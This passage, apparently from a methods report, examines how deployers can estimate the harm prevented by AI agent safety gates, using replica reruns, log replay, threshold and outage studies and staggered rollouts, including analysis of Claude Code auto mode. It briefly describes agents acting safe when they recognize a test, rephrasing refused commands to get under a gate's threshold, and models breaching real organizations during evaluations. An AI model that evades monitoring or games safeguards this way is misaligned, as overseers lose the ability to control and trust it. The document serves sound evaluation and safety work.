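The $300 repair cost is probably lower than it would be without the gate. During the holdout, engineers watch each release and have a tested undo ready, so they can reverse mistakes quickly. If the deployer switched the gate off, some of the same mistakes might go unnoticed for weeks. The consenting customers may also be unusual, since people with good backups have less reason to refuse, so the deployer should be careful about applying the result to everyone else.

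The result doesn't cover the actions on the exclusion list, where the largest losses are likely to be. It also can't show that the $2,000 cap is safe for the eligible actions. By the rule of three, even if none of the 200 releases costs more than that, up to 60 of the 4,000 actions still might.

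## Can a blocked action be run in a replica instead?

A holdout has to leave out the actions that could do the most damage. A deployer can still run them in a *replica environment*, an isolated copy of the systems an agent works on, where a blocked deletion, for example, wouldn't destroy any real data.

When the gate blocks an action, software saves a *snapshot*, a record of the environment and the agent from which the run can continue later. The snapshot must include the files, databases and running programs, the agent's conversation so far, and the number of steps and retries the agent has left. The live agent then continues from the refusal as usual. Later, the deployer restores the snapshot in isolation, lets the action run and the agent finish the task, and checks the final state for damage.

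The deployer can also restore the same snapshot a second time and refuse the action. This shows the outcomes of both allowing and blocking the same action, while a live gate only ever shows one of them. Agents don't behave identically every time, so each version needs several runs. Comparing the two versions within the replica is better than comparing a replica run with what happened live, because a flaw in the replica then affects both versions and partly cancels out.

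In the branch example, a replica of the repository server would show whether the deleted branches held unmerged work. It wouldn't show whether a colleague had a local copy unless it also included everyone's laptop. The loss was half an hour with a local copy and 40 hours without one.

### Finding the damage

Checking the final state is harder than it sounds. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two ways to check it in three test environments. One language model read the transcript of what the agent did and said. Another searched the files and other data the agent left behind, without access to the transcript.

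Both models gave a verdict on 127 real harms. They both caught 66 and both missed 18. The model that searched the environment caught another 33, and the one that read the transcript caught another ten. Counting a run as harmful when either model reports harm would catch 86%, but it also produces more false alarms. In the one environment with a large set of harmless runs, the model that searched the environment wrongly flagged 14 of 86, and the transcript reader wrongly flagged six.

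Giving both sources to a single model worked less well. In the computer-use tests, that model made about half as many checks as the model without the transcript, and it missed more harms overall.

Some of the misses would matter for a replica. In one case, the damage had not yet appeared when the model looked. In another, the model couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A deployer can avoid the second mistake by comparing the final state with the snapshot.

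### What replaying a log can settle

Some questions about a gate can be answered from a log, without rerunning the agent. Zhao and colleagues use the log of an agent that worked without a gate to estimate how much harm it would have done with one. For each *episode* (one run of the agent on one task), software applies the gate's rule to the recorded actions in order until it reaches one the gate would have blocked.

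If the gate's decisions would have matched the log throughout, the logged outcome stands. If a stopping gate would have ended the run, any harm up to that point still counts, and the deployer has to assign a value to the stop. Zhao and colleagues treat the stop as a failed task with no further harm. If a retry gate would have refused an action and let the agent continue, the log doesn't record what the agent would have done next. The deployer then needs similar cases from the log, a rerun from a snapshot, or worst-case bounds.

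Their example has four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would end the run at the third action. Suppose the log records only that the episode did harm, not which action caused it. The gate would have prevented the harm if the fourth action caused it, but not if the second did. The deployer can sometimes reconstruct when the harm occurred. In a simulated airline booking system, rerunning an automatic checker on the recorded actions recovered this timing in all 1,200 episodes.

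Replay is less informative when tasks are long or the model changes. In another log, a retry gate would have left 77% of episodes alone at the first step, but only 57% over 40 steps. A new model from the same family reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, while the original model reproduced all of them. An old log may therefore be almost no help in predicting a new model's actions.

### Two retry gates

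In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters through 7,200 command-line episodes in a sandbox. An episode counted as harmful if the agent used the network, changed files or ran destructive commands outside its permitted folders, or gave itself extra privileges. With no gate, 34.5% of episodes were harmful. The team then assessed two retry gates with different thresholds:

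| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a block | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Harm rate, with reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Harm rate, live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Prevented harm, with reruns | 0.065 | 0.186 |
| Prevented harm, live runs | 0.057 | 0.179 |

(The last two rows subtract each harm rate from the rate with no gate.)

The low end of each range assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the high end assumes that it breaks a rule whenever it has another step. From the log alone, we can't rule out that gate 1 prevented nothing or that gate 2 was worse than no gate.

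The calculation for gate 2 shows how the reruns settle this. The gate would have blocked nothing in 4,271 episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92, it would have blocked only the last step, too late for the agent to retry, and 23 of those had already done harm. The team restored the other 2,837 from snapshots, refused the flagged action, and let the agent continue; 730 of these reruns were harmful. The total is 1,140 harmful episodes out of 7,200, a rate of 0.158. About 420 of the harmful episodes did no harm until after the refusal.

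Ignoring those 420 leads to bad decisions. The team had set a rule that a gate must limit harm to at most 25% of episodes and let the agent complete at least 37% of tasks. In both the live runs and the reruns, gate 2 passed and gate 1 failed. Treating every refusal as the end of the run would have reversed both results.

The reruns came within 0.009 of the live harm rates, and the team had fixed its predictions before looking at the live data. This is strong evidence that the method can work in a simple sandbox. However, an error in a harm rate becomes a proportionally larger error in prevented harm, because prevented harm is the difference between two rates. The reruns overstated what gate 1 prevented by about 15% and what gate 2 prevented by 4%. In all four such comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, live harm was slightly higher than the reruns predicted.

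In the airline test, the reruns and live runs also matched to within a permitted difference of 0.03. But the gate reduced the harm rate by only about 0.014, from 0.512 to 0.498, so the match is weak evidence about how much harm the gate prevented.

The results also show that counting blocks would overstate how much the gates reduced the number of harmful episodes. Gate 1 interrupted 1,032 episodes and, based on the reruns, reduced the number of harmful ones by about 470. Gate 2 interrupted 2,929 and reduced the number by about 1,340. Both gates led to about 45 fewer harmful episodes for every 100 they interrupted.

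### What the reruns cost

The reruns took 15% of the agent calls that the team used to test both gates live, and half as many as a smaller live test just large enough to reach both decisions nine times out of ten. These figures assume the log already exists. Creating the log and then running the reruns would have taken more than twice as many calls as the smaller live test.

Snapshots took about three seconds each to save and averaged 61 megabytes per episode. The team saved 16,456 of them and later worked out that 6,332 would have been enough, because a gate with a fixed threshold can only make its first block at an action that scores higher than every earlier one. In the four-action example, the last action could never be the first one blocked, because any threshold low enough to block its score of 0.30 would already have blocked the earlier action that scored 0.97. A deployer with a single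 gate needs to save a snapshot only when the gate blocks an action, though a copy of a production database could be far larger than 61 megabytes.

Zhao and colleagues had a log from an agent running without a gate, and used reruns to find out what the agent would do after a refusal, whereas a deployer whose gate is already running has logged the refusals and needs reruns to find out what the blocked actions would have done. The effects of a blocked action are probably harder to reproduce in a replica, because the action might have changed a shared database or contacted another company, while a refusal changes nothing outside the agent's conversation.

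### When the copy is wrong

*Restoration error* is the difference between what happens after restoring a snapshot and what would have happened live. Its size, $\gamma$, is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome. If a share $m$ of all episodes depends on reruns, the estimated harm rate can be wrong by up to $m\gamma$.

More reruns give a better estimate of how often the agent does harm in the replica, but they don't reduce this error, because the live rate may be different. Suppose a deployer wants to show that the harm rate is below some ceiling, and the true rate is below it by $\zeta$. Zhao and colleagues prove that if $m\gamma\ge\zeta$, no number of reruns is enough to show this. A safe gate with an accurate replica and an unsafe gate with a replica that understates harm could produce the same results, so any test that approves the safe gate would approve the unsafe one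 just as often.

If the error is smaller than that, the test needs on average at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(p,\;p+\zeta/m-\gamma)}$$

reruns, where $p$ is the harm rate among the open episodes and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the limit for live tests. As an invented example, say the log shows that 10% of episodes are harmful and leaves 40% open, and 15% of the open ones would turn out harmful. The true rate is then 16%. With a ceiling of 20%, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the minimum is:

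| Restoration error | Reruns needed |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 5 percentage points | 284 |
| 9 percentage points | About 6,300 |
| 10 percentage points or more | No number is enough |

A live test that did not use the log would need at least 450 episodes, so it needs fewer runs than a replica test once the restoration error exceeds about six points. However, live runs can do real harm.

The size of the error is hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues checked that the restored files matched the originals, but not the rest of the environment. In one of their earlier attempts, all ten trials that restored a run partway through failed their checks. Comparing the replica's overall harm rate with that of live runs helps, but errors for different kinds of action can cancel. A replica could overstate the harm from deletions and understate the harm from emails, yet have the right average.

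A deployer should therefore compare the replica's results with real outcomes separately for each type of action. For reversible actions, it could do this with a small holdout. The doubly robust estimator fits this well, because it can use the replica's result as its prediction and correct it with the outcomes of the released actions. For irreversible actions, the deployer can't make this check and has to trust the replica.

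### What a replica leaves out

A replica contains software but not the people who use it. It can show that an agent would have sent a customer list to the wrong address, but not what the recipient would have done with it, so it can understate harm. It can also overstate harm, because nobody in the replica notices a missing file and restores it within the hour.

A replica also lacks outside services, unless their owners provide a test version. In the PocketOS case, a replica that applied the 48-hour delay from Railway's dashboard to every deletion would have made the agent's command look reversible.

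If the replica contains working passwords and access tokens, the agent can use them on real systems, but if they are fake, some actions that would have succeeded live will fail. The deployer can issue credentials that work only inside the replica, though this requires copying the systems they give access to as well.

A replica run usually ends when the agent finishes, so it also misses delayed effects. Leaving the replica running for a month can reveal problems with scheduled jobs and expiring certificates, but not harm that depends on real use, such as a pricing error that appears only when customers place orders.

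An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Zhao and colleagues ran 400 tasks twice with a gate that could stop a run, and the agent's instructions included a notice about the gate only the second time. The gate stopped 153 runs without the notice and 181 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ten runs were harmful in each case. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent reacted to the meaning of the notice or just to the changed wording of its prompt.

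Restoring a snapshot partway through a real task has an advantage over writing a test from scratch, because everything the agent saw before the block is real. After the block, the agent may notice that it is in a replica, for example when every outside service stops responding. An agent that wanted to look safe could then behave well until it was back in the real environment. The agents in these experiments came from one family of open-weight models and worked in a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline. The study also assumes that they were not trying to evade oversight. The close match between reruns and live runs is therefore nearer to a best case than to what a deployer should expect from a copy of a whole company's systems.

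### Simulated tools

If a system is too difficult to copy, a language model can simulate it. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024) describes ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, in which a model generates the output that a tool might return. Researchers can use it to test an agent with tools they can't access.

Simulating a blocked action with a model is useful for discovering what kinds of mistakes an agent makes, but a poor way to measure prevented harm. To simulate the branch deletion, the model would have to invent whether the branches held unmerged work, which is what the deployer wants to find out. Repeating the simulation would only show how often the model invents a bad outcome.

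Some newer simulations use fixed rules instead. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, builds environments from a limited number of states and the moves between them. These environments need about a hundredth of the memory and start-up time of containers (isolated packages that run real software), so one eight-core machine can run more than 10,000 at once. The laboratory uses them to train safer agents, which takes many runs. But they contain only the consequences that someone thought to include.

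For physical actions, a simulator may be the only option. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated household robot on 300 harmful instructions, such as starting a fire, in five disguised versions. It scored each run by whether the harm occurred in the simulated home. With no guardrail (the paper's term for a system like a gate), an average of 47.7% of the instructions ended in harm. In the rest, the robot refused, failed or did something else, so blocking it would not have prevented any harm.

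One guardrail intervened in 60% of runs and reduced harm by 27.6 percentage points, to 20.1%. Another intervened in only 18% of runs but reduced harm by 23.9 points. Blocking can't explain all of the second reduction, because a guardrail can't prevent harm in a run where it doesn't intervene. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the robot made different plans each time. Starting the blocked and unblocked versions from a snapshot taken at the block would remove any differences that arose before it.

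### Agents with and without a gate

Most comparisons start both versions at the beginning of the task instead. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) contains 45 computer tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the obvious shortcut does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites that should stay. Automatic checks of the final state determine whether the agent finished the task and whether it damaged anything else.

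Without a gate, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. The researchers added a retry gate that allowed two further attempts after a block. With it, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 15 unsafely, and the gate ended the other two. The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe one, but it also stopped a run that was safe without it. These changes are so few that the agent's ordinary variation from run to run could account for some or all of them.

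The same gate had correctly judged 79.9% of actions in a separate test of single decisions, but it correctly judged only half of the actions taken from these modified tasks. A deployer who knew only the first figure would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on these tasks.

*AgentGuard* found a much larger effect. Claude Code attempted each of 100 coding tasks three times with the learned guardrails and three times without, always from the same copy of a repository. The guardrails reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7% and increased the share of fully successful runs from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the guardrails are extra instructions to the agent and can't block anything, so these results don't apply to a gate. "Abnormal" also covers faults that may do no damage, such as an unsupported claim in a report. The human reviewers could see which runs had the guardrails,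 which may have influenced their judgments.

Benchmarks like these measure the right quantity, a safeguard's effect on whole tasks, but researchers design the tasks to cause trouble. Every *AgentGuard* task includes a step intended to provoke bad behaviour, and ordinary work contains far fewer such steps. To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents with its own agents, a deployer would need a random sample of those agents' real tasks.

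### When isolation fails

Running a dangerous action in a replica is safe only if its effects stay inside the replica. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

An isolation failure has the same effect as accidentally releasing a blocked action. Suppose a deployer runs all 300 flagged database commands in a replica, and each run has a 1% chance of reaching the real database. This is equivalent to a holdout that releases each command with 1% probability, which the deployer had already ruled out. The risk could be worse in practice because failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, a single wrong network setting exposes every run until someone notices it.

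The replica should have no connection to production systems or the internet, and no credentials that work anywhere else. The deployer also needs to test the isolation before running anything dangerous, for instance by trying to reach a harmless real server from inside the replica. Strict isolation makes the replica less realistic, which can make the estimate of what blocking prevents less accurate, but that is a much smaller problem than losing a real database.

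### Methods that run nothing

Some studies avoid the danger by running no dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. They also became less careful, refusing about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

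This is good evidence that auto mode detects obvious danger more reliably than people clicking through prompts, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users.

But the study doesn't measure prevented harm, because the researchers chose the commands and nobody saw what those commands would have done. Like auto mode's error rates, the result doesn't show how often agents propose such commands in real work or how much harm each would do.

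Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison counts harm in real use, but people weren't assigned to a mode at random. Those who work on sensitive systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, so their sessions could have been more dangerous from the start.

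A deployer can also ask experts to inspect blocked actions, including irreversible ones, and estimate the harm each would have done. The result is the expert's prediction, which may be accurate for a simple deletion but little better than a guess for a leaked customer list.

In *OSGuard*, the people who labelled each action saw only what the gate would see. That is a fair way to score a gate's judgment, but reviewers measuring prevented harm should be told to investigate as much as possible. Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are accurate. The three in the *AgentGuard* study agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they could all have shared a bias in favour of the guarded runs.

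To check for such errors, the deployer can mix allowed actions in with the blocked ones without telling reviewers which are which. The allowed actions ran, so the deployer can compare the reviewers' predictions with what happened. If reviewers expected harm from 10% of the allowed actions and only 1% caused any, their estimates for the blocked ones are probably too high too. The deployer can correct for this only approximately, because the gate selected which actions to allow, and reviewers who are accurate about routine file edits may still be wrong about a command that deletes a database.

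## What can threshold changes, outages and staggered rollouts show?

Replicas and expert reviewers only predict what a blocked action would do on live systems. A deployer can sometimes observe the effects of such actions without planning any releases, because gates have thresholds, break down, and reach some customers before others. A *quasi-experiment* compares two groups that were treated differently, but not at random, so the analyst has to assume that they were alike in every other way that matters.

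### On either side of a threshold

If a gate blocks every action scoring above 50, it blocks an action scoring 50.1 and allows one scoring 49.9, although the two are probably about equally dangerous. In a *regression discontinuity* analysis, the analyst plots the outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of the threshold, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. The gap is the effect of blocking, provided that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at that score.

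As an invented example, tasks whose first risky action scores just under 50 lose 0.60 hours of work on average, and tasks just over 50 lose 0.25. Other rules usually blur the gap by blocking some low-scoring actions and approving some high-scoring ones. If the share blocked rises from 10% to 90% at the threshold, the score decides the outcome for only 80% of the actions there. For those actions, blocking saves

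$$\frac{0.60-0.25}{0.90-0.10}\approx 0.44\text{ hours.}$$

This version of the method, called *fuzzy* regression discontinuity, has had a very large test on Facebook. The company scores comments from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. It hides a comment that passes one threshold, and deletes it and warns its author if it passes a higher one. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million public comments that adult US users posted in English between June and August 2022. For each thread and each user, they took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold, gave more weight to the comments closest to it, and looked at what happened next:

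| | Average just below the deletion threshold | Estimated effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later comments hidden or deleted in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| First offender's comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| First offender's comments hidden or deleted in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |

(A short thread had at most 20 comments before the one in question, and a first offender is someone with no recent violation.)

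After 28 days, the difference in how much first offenders wrote was no longer statistically significant, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting fewer of their comments. Other people in short threads also broke the rules less after a deletion. The study found no significant effect from deleting comments in longer threads or from hiding them in threads of any length.

Short threads improved partly because they had fewer comments. On these averages, the share of later comments that broke the rules fell from about 5.4% to 3.8%, a much smaller drop than in the number of rule-breaking comments. The study also leaves out the harm that the deleted comment would have done to readers, because it measures only what people did afterwards. A gate's deployer would leave a similar gap by studying what agents do after a refusal but not what the refused action would have done.

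### Why the result stays near the threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues stress that they could measure effects only at the thresholds. Hiding might have more effect on comments with higher scores. Facebook hides most comments that score just below the deletion threshold, so their deletion result compares deletion with hiding. The effect of deleting a comment rather than leaving it alone could be larger.

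The actions a gate blocks near its threshold are usually the least worrying ones it blocks. In the earlier example with 12,000 flagged actions, 5% of those scoring 50 to 80 were harmful, as were 40% of those scoring above 80. At the threshold of 50, the rate might be 2%. A deployer who applied that rate to all 12,000 would estimate 240 harmful actions instead of 1,300.

Raising the threshold makes outcomes visible for a slightly wider range of scores. If the deployer raises it from 50 to 60, actions that score between the two start to run. Every such action runs from that day on, so the change needs the same limits as a holdout, including the exclusion of irreversible actions.

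The method also fails if the people or agents being scored can control which side of the threshold they fall on. A Facebook user who knew the score in advance could reword a comment until it passed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely and found no unusual cluster of comments just below either threshold. They also repeated the analysis on behaviour from before the comment was posted, since deleting the comment couldn't have changed that behaviour, and found no significant difference in any of the 48 comparisons.

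Agents are more likely to cause this problem because an agent behind a retry gate sees the refusal and can rephrase its command. The actions just under the threshold may then include second attempts at blocked ones, which would make them more dangerous than the actions just above it. To avoid this, the analyst should use only the score of the first attempt in each task.

Small deployers may not have enough actions near the threshold. The Facebook estimates for deletion in short threads used about 190,000 threads, while a gate that flags 12,000 actions a quarter might have a few hundred within a point or two of its threshold. The method also requires the gate to produce a score. Auto mode's classifier gives a yes or no, so a developer would have to log a finer measure, such as the probability the model gave to each answer.

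### When the safeguard goes down

An outage can show what happens to actions at every score. In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from the English-language Wikipedia, stopped working four times, for several days to several weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared these periods with normal operation. Bad edits took almost twice as long to disappear when the bot was down. Editors initially undid a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but caught up later.

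The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), which reviewed the paper, adds that bots make the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the edit. No other tool reverted edits this quickly while ClueBot NG was down. The bot therefore seems to have sped up the removal of vandalism that people would have removed anyway, so counting its reverts as prevented vandalism would overstate its effect. The delay during the outages still did some harm, because more readers saw the bad edits.

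The equivalent for an agent would be a deletion that a colleague notices and reverses the next day. If the agent instead emails out a customer list, nobody can undo that.

Outage studies are reliable only if the periods with and without the safeguard are otherwise alike. A surge in traffic might overload the gate and also cause more accidents, and a network fault might stop the gate and the backups together. Engineers who know the gate is down may watch more closely or tell users to postpone risky work, so the outage would appear less harmful than permanent removal. Four outages also give only four separate chances for such coincidences to cancel out, however many edits each outage contains.

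Attackers who notice an outage may make more attempts, which complicates estimates of the gate's effect. Suppose they normally make 100 attempts a day and the gate stops 90. If the gate fails and nobody notices, successful attacks rise from 10 to 100 a day, an increase of 90. If the attackers do notice, they might make 300 attempts, all successful, for an increase of 290. The larger figure may be right for a permanent, public shutdown, since a gate also discourages people from trying, but it overstates how many current attempts the gate blocks.

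An outage may also be too short to learn from. If there are normally five harms per 10,000 sessions, an outage that covers 2,000 sessions should include about one. Three harms would look like a large increase, but there is an 8% chance of seeing at least that many even if the outage made no difference.

Many systems stop everything when a safety check goes down, so those outages show nothing about blocked actions. Other systems fall back on a different check. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that if auto mode is selected but unavailable, the session starts in manual mode, where the user approves actions. Comparing those sessions with normal auto mode sessions would measure auto mode against human approval.

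### The Baxstrom patients

A court ruling once led New York to end a safeguard, confinement in secure hospitals, for almost a thousand people whom psychiatrists had judged dangerous. Johnnie Baxstrom, convicted of assault in New York in 1958, was in a mental hospital run by the prison service when his sentence ended in 1961. The state kept him there because its psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for a civil hospital. In February 1966, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that this denied him equal protection of the law, since nobody had properly reviewed whether he was dangerous. New York then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 civil ones.

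Steadman, in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, followed what happened to them until 1970. He used a sample of 246 patients for most of the details:

| Outcome by 1970 | Share |
|---|---|
| Returned to a secure hospital | 2.7% of all 967 |
| Convicted of a crime | 7% of the 121 in the sample who were released into the community |
| Arrested | 17% of the same 121 |
| Any record of assault, in hospital or outside | 20% of the sample |

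Most of the predictions were wrong by any of these measures, but the error rate depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. Someone deploying a gate has the same choice, since they can count every unauthorized deletion or only those that set back someone's work.

This evidence is stronger because the court's ruling applied to the whole group. Nobody selected the patients who seemed safest, the way users choose to override blocks they believe are mistaken. Steadman also compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer during the previous two years. Of the approved patients, 6% had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients, which suggests that the psychiatrists could distinguish risk to some extent. However, the approved patients were also at least ten years older on average, which may explain much of the difference.

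Even the strongest predictors Steadman found were little help in deciding about individual patients. The patients who had to return to secure hospitals were younger and had worse criminal histories, but over 90% of the patients with the worst histories never went back.

Some safeguards remained after the ruling, since half the patients were still in civil hospitals four and a half years later. The patients had also spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, and many may have been much more dangerous when they arrived there. When the director of one of the secure hospitals asked whether the results meant such hospitals should close, Steadman said he didn't intend that conclusion.

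A comparable event for a gate would be a developer withdrawing a rule for everybody, or a faulty update that stops enforcing it. To learn what the rule had prevented, the deployer would need to identify the newly allowed actions and track their outcomes. The result is less useful if blocked actions are queued and all released later, because deleting a branch in December may do less harm than in June, when a colleague still needed it.

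### Comparing early and late adopters

Many outages and court rulings affect everyone at once, so any other change at the same time gets mixed in with the effect. A staggered rollout provides a group that doesn't have the gate yet. In this invented case, one group of customers gets the gate a month before another:

| Harms per 10,000 sessions | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
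| Early group, which gets the gate | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Late group, still without it | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The late group improved by one harm without the gate, perhaps because of a better model. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts that change from the early group's change:

$$(5-8)-(6-7)=-2.$$

The gate therefore appears to have prevented two harms per 10,000 sessions. This estimate assumes that without the gate, both groups' harm rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption, called *parallel trends*, fails if, for example, the deployer gave the gate first to customers who had just had an unlucky month, since their harm rate would probably have fallen anyway. The analyst can check whether the two groups' rates moved together in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to.

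The estimate also needs a lot of sessions. With 100,000 sessions in each of the four cells, the 95% interval runs from about five prevented harms per 10,000 to one extra harm. With a million in each, it runs from about three prevented to one prevented. (Both intervals treat sessions as independent.)

A rollout study should also count the useful work that a restriction prevents. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) studies wikis that began requiring contributors to have accounts, and measures both low-quality and higher-quality edits on each wiki over time. It counts an edit as low quality if another user later reverts it completely. Only one in 31 edits in its data was low quality by this definition, so a rule that discouraged all edits equally would prevent 30 higher-quality edits for every low-quality one.

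### When the effect changes over time

Difference-in-differences can give badly wrong answers when a gate becomes more effective after its first month, perhaps because the developer tunes it. Suppose it prevents two harms per 10,000 sessions in a group's first month and four in its second, and the harm rates without it would stay at 8 and 7:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, gate from month 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
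| Late group, gate from month 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

From month 1 to month 2, the comparison correctly gives −2. From month 2 to month 3, an analyst might measure the late group's change against the early group's:

$$(5-7)-(4-6)=0.$$

The gate now seems to have no effect. The early group is a bad comparison because its gate was still improving during that month. If the early group had fallen to 3 instead of 4, the gate would appear to cause harm.

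The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the standard regression for staggered rollouts is a weighted average of all such two-group comparisons, including the bad ones. With equal-sized groups, the regression here gives −1, although the gate prevents an average of 2.7 harms per 10,000 sessions where it runs.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed a method that avoids the bad comparisons. It estimates the effect for each group in each period, comparing that group only with groups that don't have the treatment yet or never get it. That gives the correct −2 for month 2. By month 3 every group has the gate, so the method can't estimate the early group's −4. To measure a gate's long-term effect, a deployer would have to leave some customers without it for a long time.

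### The auto mode rollout

Anthropic's rollout of auto mode had the right structure for such a study. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) records a research preview for the Team plan on 24 March and general availability on 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to review the change.

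Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. That release was out by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, so the two groups had different defaults for about six weeks at most. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced another stage for the following week, covering most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

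An analyst could compare the change in harm on the early plans after 14 August with the change on the later ones. This would measure the effect of the default, which is smaller than the effect of auto mode because some people had already turned auto mode on and others kept a different setting. Suppose the share of sessions in auto mode rose from 30% to 80% on the early plans and from 30% to 35% on the later ones, a difference of 45 percentage points. If harm fell by 0.9 per 10,000 sessions more on the early plans than on the later ones, the estimate would be 0.9/0.45, or two harms prevented per 10,000 sessions that switched.

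This would be useful evidence about real work and would include harm from actions the gate allows, which a holdout never tests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples from benchmark tasks in which auto mode let through exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote source code, and in the other, an option for updating a database also dropped three tables. A count of harm across whole sessions could include both.

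However, the result would probably compare the gate mostly with manual approval, rather than with no gate. Users who had set a different default kept it, so most of those switched by the new default had probably been answering prompts by hand. They approved 97% of those prompts, according to Anthropic, but may have rejected some of the worst actions. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest rules that pre-approve shell commands, so the switch changes two safeguards at once.

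Parallel trends would be hard to defend too. Enterprise administrators can set the permission mode for everyone in their organization, and enterprise customers probably do different kinds of work. On the early plans, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier a week before the default changed, so some users may have switched in advance. Sessions in auto mode can also run longer, so harm per session might rise only because more work happens in each session. An analyst would need to measure harm per task or per hour of work as well.

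Three searches, one each of the open web, a preprint archive and the news, found no published analysis of the rollout.

### Why 6.3% against 2.4% is not the gate's effect

The closest published evidence is the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier, in which a model grader found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026, before the default changed, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. The gap held at every severity level tested.

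Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports this as manual approval being more than twice as likely "to result in harmful actions". That wording implies that the permission mode caused the difference, but users chose their own mode. Auto mode was optional and not yet available to everyone. The people who used it may have been more experienced, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. But they might also have given it long, unattended jobs with more chances for something to go wrong, which would make the comparison understate its benefit.

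The restriction to flagged sessions is at least as serious, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and auto mode may affect which sessions get flagged. Imagine a million sessions in each mode, with exactly 63 harmful ones in each:

| | All sessions | Flagged | Harmful | Share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 1,000,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% |

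The two modes could be equally safe and still produce the published percentages if blocked attempts trigger a review, because that would add many harmless sessions to the auto mode total. If the system instead flags fewer auto mode sessions, the true difference is larger than it looks. Flagging sessions based on what Claude proposed before any permission check would make the comparison fairer, but Anthropic doesn't say in its post what causes a flag.

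Errors by the grading model could also shrink or exaggerate the gap. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sessions as harmful in both modes, and missed no harmful ones, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, an even greater advantage for auto mode. But if it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless manual sessions and no harmless auto mode sessions, the true rate would be 2.4% in both. Such a difference could arise if the model treats a click on "approve" as less than an explicit request. Human graders who couldn't see the permission mode could check a sample.

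The post doesn't give the number of sessions behind the percentages either. With 1,000 in each mode, the difference of 3.9 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points. With 200, it would be about four points, and chance alone could explain the difference.

The comparison is still weak evidence in auto mode's favour, and it is consistent with the study of paid testers. Anthropic could learn more by having the same model grade a random sample of all sessions from the early and late plans, before and after 14 August.

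### Using an outage and causing one

Studying a past outage exposes nobody to further danger. Geiger and Halfaker did not turn off ClueBot NG, and Steadman began his research four years after the court ordered the transfers for legal reasons. After an outage, a deployer can study irreversible actions that it could never release in a holdout. The deployer should keep the logs, trace which actions ran, and tell the people affected.

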